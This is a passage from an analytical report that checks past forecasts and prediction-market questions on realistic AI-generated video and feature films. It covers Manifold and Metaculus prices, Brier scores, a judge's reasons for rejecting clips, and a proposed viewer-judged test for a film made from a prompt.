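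One of the report's scenarios was a realistic fake video of a head of state making inflammatory remarks. This requires only altered footage, which is below level 2, and the Tom Cruise videos of 2021 suggest that it became possible within the five years, at least for skilled people.

The row of faces was also a good guide to the direction of progress. Generated faces continued to improve, and images of other subjects later improved too. By 2025, viewers in several tests could hardly tell generated images from photographs.

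It was a poor guide to the speed at which video would follow. The 2014 face is about 50 pixels wide and the 2017 face is 1,024, so the number of pixels grew roughly 7.5-fold each year. A five-second clip at 1280 by 720 has about 105 times as many pixels as the 2017 face. At the same rate of growth, such clips would have arrived after

$$\frac{\ln 105}{\ln 7.5} \approx 2.3 \text{ years}$$

or in early 2020. Brundage and colleagues made no such calculation, but a reader could easily draw a similar conclusion from the pictures. Five-second clips that viewers could barely tell from real ones appear in the tests of 2026, about six years later than that.

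Two features of the row explain most of the error. All four pictures are faces, and models of more varied subjects took five years longer to reach the same size. The pictures are also still, so they gave no evidence of how hard it would be to keep a face consistent as it turned.

Adversarial networks produced all four faces, whereas diffusion models produced most of the later progress. This change does not rule out extending the trend, because a trend can continue when one method replaces another. But four pictures, each from a different team and picked as a striking example of its year, are too few to establish a rate.

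### What Anderson and Lyu expected

In 2021, Anderson predicted that face-swap software would stall and that truly convincing fakes would come from other methods, such as synthesizing whole people. This is a claim about level 2, and the evidence from 2026 mostly supports it. In the DF26 experiment, clips generated entirely from text were about as hard to recognize as face swaps, and clips that started from a real frame were harder.

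The same experiment slightly supports the idea that face swaps would stall, because a method from 2021 still did better than the average swap. But developers have since built diffusion models into face-swapping tools, so the two approaches are less distinct than they were when Anderson wrote. The prediction also had no date, so it can be judged on the direction of progress but not on its timing.

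In January 2026, Lyu predicted that deepfakes would move from finished clips to real-time synthesis over the following year, including people in video calls who are generated as they speak. A convincing participant would have to meet the level 2 standard continuously, and over a long call would approach level 4, because the face, voice and room would have to stay the same for minutes.

By December 2026, systems such as Orbis and Genie 4 had made the first part of the prediction come true. There is no comparable evidence for the second part. The viewer tests used short recorded clips, so viewers could not ask the person on the screen a question. Live video calls would be a harder test for the model, although a small picture and a poor connection would hide some of its faults.

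Lyu's forecast was also easier to make than Anderson's. Systems that show the first seconds of a video while still generating the rest already existed in 2025, so Lyu only had to assume they would get faster and better by 2026. Anderson had to base a forecast on a method that was still rudimentary instead of the leading method of the time.

### Early or late?

The errors run in both directions. The survey dates for the new-angle video were probably too late on the easier reading of the task and about right on the harder one. Extending the row of faces to video by pixel count gives a date several years too early. The scenario of the faked head of state was roughly on time, Anderson's forecast has no date to check, and part of Lyu's is still unresolved.

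These cases cannot confirm that people are too cautious about tasks that start from real footage and too hopeful about scenes made from nothing, though that pattern would fit the history of the technology. If a forecaster is equally likely to be early or late, five errors in a row on the same side would happen about 6% of the time ($2 \times 0.5^5$), and it takes six to fall below the usual 5% threshold. There are fewer than six dated forecasts here, and they are not independent, because the same few advances in image generation affected them all.

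## Prediction markets and bets

A prediction market stays open for months or years, so traders can update its forecast whenever a new model comes out, whereas a survey records only what people thought on the day they answered it. The market also has written rules for determining who was right.

### From a price to a probability

On Manifold, people trade with play money called mana (Ṁ). A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If a YES share costs Ṁ0.26, a trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects a profit of 0.40 − 0.26 = Ṁ0.14 per share and buys, which raises the price. Someone who thinks the chance is 12% buys NO shares at Ṁ0.74, which lowers the YES price. Manifold displays the current YES price as the probability.

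On the forecasting sites Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, each participant enters a probability instead of trading, and the site combines their probabilities into one crowd forecast.

According to *Predicting the future with the power of the internet*, Manifold's prices are well calibrated, meaning events priced at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Prices are less accurate in less active markets, and Manifold's calibration chart leaves out markets with fewer than 15 traders. Good calibration across all questions does not guarantee good calibration on long-running questions about AI video.

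For a single question, the Brier score used to grade the 2016 survey is just the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

### Two crowd forecasts

In Metaculus' *A is in the I of the beholder #1*, subtitled "Wait, is this video for real?", 103 forecasters put the chance at 63%. The middle half of their answers ran from 48% to 75%. The question resolved No, so the score is

$$B = (0.63 - 0)^2 = 0.397$$

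The crowd scored worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50%. But one poor score is weak evidence of poor judgement, because even if 63% had been the right probability, there would still have been a 37% chance that the event wouldn't happen.

A companion question, Metaculus' *A is in the I of the beholder #2* (2016), opened in April 2016, closed that October and resolved No in January 2019, with the crowd at 41%. The first question probably covers much the same period. If so, forecasters leaned towards Yes on a question about years when the best-known fake videos were still face swaps. The subtitle could describe a good face swap, but whether one would count depends on the resolution criteria.

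The crowd's final forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix, Hulu, Disney+* was 1%. No such release came before the deadline of 1 September 2023, so the forecast scored 0.0001 by the same measure, which is almost perfect.

The rules set a low standard for the technology. The work had to last only 20 minutes, it could start from real footage, and a series of still images would count if the makers had used text-to-video software. The rules did not require realism or a good story. A script by ChatGPT filmed in the usual way would not count, nor would a film with a few generated scenes. The 1% was mainly a forecast of what streaming companies would do, because the difficult part was getting one of six large services to release the film. This had to happen within eight months at most, since the question mentions an award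 from 2023.

### Realistic animal movement

A Manifold user called Jacy tried to write a question about the technology itself. *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2025?* required a model to produce five-second clips of a single animal in action, such as a snake slithering or a whale jumping; walking was not enough. A company could pick its best clips, even if each took ten tries, but one lucky clip was not sufficient. Fewer than 10% of casual, attentive viewers should suspect the one generated clip in a compilation of 20 presented as real.

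One trader noticed that a developer could exploit a loophole by training a model to output the same real video of a dog for every prompt. Jacy added a rule requiring novel content, but admitted that novelty would be hard to judge when companies keep their training data secret.

The probability on Manifold reached 93% after OpenAI showed its first Sora clips in February 2024, although Jacy said none of them qualified. It had fallen to 66% by September and 48% by mid-December. The question resolved No at the end of the year.

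| Date of forecast | Price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 93% | 0.865 |
| September 2024 | 66% | 0.436 |
| Mid-December 2024 | 48% | 0.230 |

The later scores are better partly because less time remained for anything to change. Even so, 48% was high for a question with two weeks left and a judge who had already rejected the leading model's clips.

Jacy repeated the question on Manifold with a deadline one year later, under the title *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?* Traders submitted more than 20 clips, mostly from Sora. Jacy gave reasons for rejecting six. In one, a Dalmatian's legs passed through solid objects, and in another, a mountain goat attacked by a snow leopard moved like a rag doll. Jacy rejected five of the six at least partly because the movement was too short. A clip of a snake crossing a desert came closest, but Jacy found it too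 short, slow and simple. One trader asked what was wrong with the Sora 2 clips, and another argued that a few realistic examples should be enough. The question resolved No on 30 January 2026.

That same month, Runway published its viewer test, in which people were right only 45% to 47% of the time on clips of animals and architecture. The two results are compatible because Runway's clips started from a real frame and its animals may only have walked. Nobody ran the viewer test that Jacy's rules describe. Jacy alone judged the clips, so the No resolution means that no submitted clip satisfied one careful judge, and it is weaker evidence that no model could have made a clip that would.

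The 10% limit would also be impossible to meet with viewers who know that some clips may be generated. In Runway's test, such viewers mistook 42% of the real clips for generated ones. Jacy's version avoids this problem by presenting every clip as real, but according to the rules, the result would depend on how much people were thinking about AI at the time.

### A full film from one prompt

The largest of these markets concerns level 5, a whole film from one prompt. In February 2023 Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave AI a 2% chance of making films equal to big-budget ones by 2028. Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023), a reply on another blog, put the chance at 6%. Alexander's Manifold question has a looser standard, requiring only a "pretty good" film that is "more or less comparable" to a studio film. Its traders have always given far higher odds.

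Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) reports that Sora's arrival raised the price from about 30% to about 40%. Manifold traders traded at 37% to 40% in early 2025. Manifold listed the price at 38% that May and 26% in April 2026. Accrue's *Markets by Scott Alexander*, a listing of Manifold prices, shows 32% in June 2026, with 4,463 traders.

| Date | Price | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
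| Early February 2024 | about 30% | – |
| Late February 2024 | about 40% | OpenAI shows Sora |
| May 2025 | 38% | Google releases Veo 3 |
| April 2026 | 26% | OpenAI has announced Sora's closure |
| June 2026 | 32% | Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 lead the rankings |

Veo 3 impressed the traders but hardly moved the market price. One trader took this as a sign of good calibration, and another replied that there was too little evidence to conclude that. A price should move only when traders learn something unexpected, so those who already expected a model like Veo 3 had no reason to change their forecasts.

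The fall from 38% to 26% looks like a verdict on Sora's closure, but the passage of time could explain most of it. Suppose that the film is equally likely to arrive in any month, given that it has not arrived yet. If the chance is 38% with 31 months left, then with $m$ months left it is

$$P(m) = 1 - (1-0.38)^{m/31}$$

This gives 28% in April 2026, with 21 months left, which is close to the actual price. It gives 25% in June, with 19 months left, but the actual price was 32%, so traders had become somewhat more hopeful. However, the assumption favors this explanation, because if models keep improving, most of the chance lies in the last months before the deadline, and early months without a film should lower the price less.

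The June price also predates the models that generate 30 or 45 seconds of video at once. A 90-minute film would still take 120 generations of 45 seconds each.

### Easier and harder versions

A Manifold market on whether an AI will be able to generate a full low-quality film in 2028 uses *The Room*, a famously bad film, as its standard. The plot needs only minimal coherence, and the whole film must not be too painful to watch. In September 2024 the price was 68%, almost twice that of the main question. Any film that meets the main question's higher standard also meets this one, so the two prices together imply about an even chance that an AI able to make a bad film by the deadline could also make a good one.

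Other changes in wording change the forecast just as much. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gave 70% to the same high-quality film by the end of 2029. It also gave 70% to a version set two years earlier, at the start of 2028, but that version required only a film script and no video. Accrue's *Markets by Sky* shows only 12% for an AI-generated film earning an Oscar nomination before 2030, which also depends on the Academy's voters. Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022), about a film topping the chart of a popular streaming service, has a median date of June 2029. The middle half of that forecast runs from January 2027 to July 2038, so the crowd is very uncertain about the timing.

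In mid-2026, FutureSearch called the film in the main question "highly improbable." Its forecasts come from an AI system that breaks a question into parts and researches each one. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one such forecast that took five minutes and cost $8. Alexander considers these systems about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but is less sure about long-term and unusual ones.

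FutureSearch bases its forecast on the number of conditions that one film would have to meet at once. It sees some chance that a laboratory will connect existing models into a system that meets them all, but notes that companies earn more from tools for filmmakers than from replacing them, so a laboratory able to build such a system might not do so.

### The arguments for and against

Some traders expect videos to become easier to extend as they get longer. One argues that going from a tenth of a second to one second requires a model to learn a great deal of physics, while going from one hour to two requires almost nothing new. Tianwei Yin, quoted in Scientific American, similarly expected systems to reach five minutes by the following year and an hour soon after. The trader is right that extending a long video takes little new knowledge, but it also takes greater reliability. A model that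 gets 99% of its five-second pieces right would almost never get through two hours without a mistake, unless it could find and correct its errors.

Another argument is that larger models will solve the problem. In early 2025, a trader estimated that the computing power behind the largest models was doubling every five to six months, so a 2028 model could use 1,000 times as much as Sora. That increase takes about ten doublings, or 50 to 60 months at this rate, so the estimate is at the optimistic end even counting from Sora's training. A sceptic replied that nobody had a real method for making objects persist, and pointed to a barrel that vanished within seconds in a demonstration of a game-playing model. In the experiments on scale, larger models make fewer such errors, but with diminishing returns, so the results support neither extreme.

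A third trader suggested working around unreliable models by having a second AI pick out the usable clips. If one clip in 50 is good enough, a 90-minute film made of 675 eight-second clips would require generating 33,750. At $0.10 per second of video, that would cost only about $27,000.

Selecting the good clips is difficult. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the good clips and wrongly accepts 10% of the bad ones. From 1,000 clips, 20 of them good, it would accept 18 good ones and 98 bad ones, so only about 16% of the accepted clips would be good. To raise this to 90%, the judge would have to accept no more than about one in 500 bad clips. AI judges made many more mistakes than that in the tests of generated video. Retries are also not independent. In *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, the hobbyist reports that a shot that failed on the first try was much more likely to fail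 on the second.

The same film has faults even where the individual clips are plausible. It adapts a 1908 horror novel, *The House on the Borderland*, and combines twelve AI models from five companies. The language model's first storyboard was 49 minutes long, although the instructions specified a feature-length film. In the finished version, characters admire a waterfall that is behind them, and a glass turns into a cookie, which a man eats. The hobbyist, who watched each cut and returned about 400 lines of corrections, still calls the result a failure but expects all these faults to disappear by the end of 2027.

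Films that involved much more human work have similar weaknesses. *Hell Grind* (95 minutes) and *Dreams of Violets* (75 minutes) each took thousands of generations and heavy human editing. FutureSearch cites reviews that complain of nonsensical plots and awkward dialogue. Patton (2026) reports in *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* that Higgsfield now offers anyone the prompts behind *Hell Grind*. These films show only that filmmakers can make a feature-length film using AI as a tool.

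The case against a Yes is therefore strongest on story and acting. An AI that trades on Manifold bought NO at 28.5% and put the true chance at 12% to 15%. It argued that longer clips don't provide the performances, pacing decisions and dialogue that builds, all of which a two-hour film needs. Other traders answer that ordinary viewers don't notice the subtleties of directing. That may be true of individual shots, but reviewers did notice the plots.

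Companies' financial decisions are mixed evidence about the technology's prospects. Google has entered a partnership worth about $75 million with the film company A24, while OpenAI closed Sora. OpenAI apparently did so because of cost, so the closure is weak evidence about what is technically possible. Confident predictions from inside the film industry also have a poor record. The director Joe Russo said in April 2023 that a fully AI-made film was two years away, but Landymore (2026), in *Three Years Ago Today, “Avengers” Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be*, found nothing close to an AI-generated blockbuster a year after that date.

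### What "to a prompt" allows

Much of the money bet depends on how three words of the question are interpreted. One trader thinks any collection of models would qualify, however much work went into connecting them, as long as a person could then make one film with 20 seconds of prompting or 1,000 films with 20,000 seconds. Others doubt that a prompt containing a full script would count. In 2024, Alexander sketched a system in which a language model expands a summary into 100 one-minute scenes and a video model generates each one, which suggests he is tolerant of automatic assembly.

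Two Manifold markets set stricter conditions. *Another way of putting it* limits the prompt to 2,048 characters and excludes films if a person joins the scenes or selects the best ones. *In 2030, which of the following prompts will an AI be able* adds a price limit of roughly $100 per film and lists particular prompts, because a model might be able to make some films but not others.

### Why the price may be wrong

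Manifold traders bet play money, so they lose no real money when they are wrong. Single trades of Ṁ1,000 to Ṁ2,500 have moved the film question by two percentage points, and Manifold offers new users a starting balance of Ṁ1,000. The difference between 26% in April and 32% in June could therefore come from a few enthusiasts, at least until others trade against them.

The long wait may matter more. Suppose a trader is sure the chance is 12% and could earn 25% a year on shorter questions. A NO share has an expected payout of Ṁ0.88 in 21 months, but mana invested elsewhere would grow by a factor of $1.25^{1.75}$, or about 1.48, in that time. The trader would therefore buy NO only below 0.88/1.48 = Ṁ0.60, when the price of YES is above 40%, and would buy YES only below 8%. Between those prices, the trader would buy neither. Prices of 26% to 38% are therefore possible even if the people best placed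 to correct them believe the chance is 12%.

Manifold once reduced this problem by lending traders mana against their long-term positions. One trader in the low-quality market complained that ending the loans had driven experienced traders away from five-year questions altogether.

Vague terms add a different kind of error, because traders have to forecast the judge's decision as well as the technology. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a clearly good film by early 2028 and a 25% chance of a borderline one. The right price is 15% if Alexander would reject the borderline film, 40% if Alexander would accept it, and 27.5% if the two are equally likely. Nearly all of the market's recent prices fall within that range. Traders have opened separate markets on how Alexander will decide. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, one of the largest holders of NO shares admitted to relying on Alexander to interpret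 "high quality" and "to a prompt" honestly.

### A question that viewers could settle

A sharper question would replace the judge with an audience:

> Before 1 January 2028, will an AI system make ten films from ten prompts that at least 40% of viewers prefer to a studio film?

The rules could be as follows.

- **Prompts.** The organizers write ten prompts of at most 2,048 characters and keep them secret until the test. Each asks for a live-action film of at least 90 minutes.
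- **Generation.** The system gets one attempt per prompt. Nobody edits the films or chooses between versions.
- **Viewers.** The organizers recruit 400 adults, 40 for each generated film. Each watches that film and a studio film of the same genre with a budget above $50 million, one they have not seen before. The order is random, and nobody tells them how either film was made.
- **Result.** Viewers say which film was better. The answer is Yes if at least 160 of the 400 choose the generated one, and No otherwise.
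- **No test.** If no developer submits a system, the organizers cancel the question and return the stakes.

The 40% threshold gives "pretty good" a definite meaning. If viewers' choices are independent, a system whose films 35% of people would prefer has about a 2% chance of passing, and one at 45% has about a 98% chance. Ten films are a small sample, so another ten prompts could give a different result. The last rule prevents the question from resolving No only because nobody tried, but it also lets developers wait to enter until they expect to win.

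After choosing, viewers could also say whether they thought a camera had recorded each film. Their answers would not affect the outcome, but they would measure photorealism over 90 minutes, whereas the longest clips in the viewer tests so far lasted 12 seconds.
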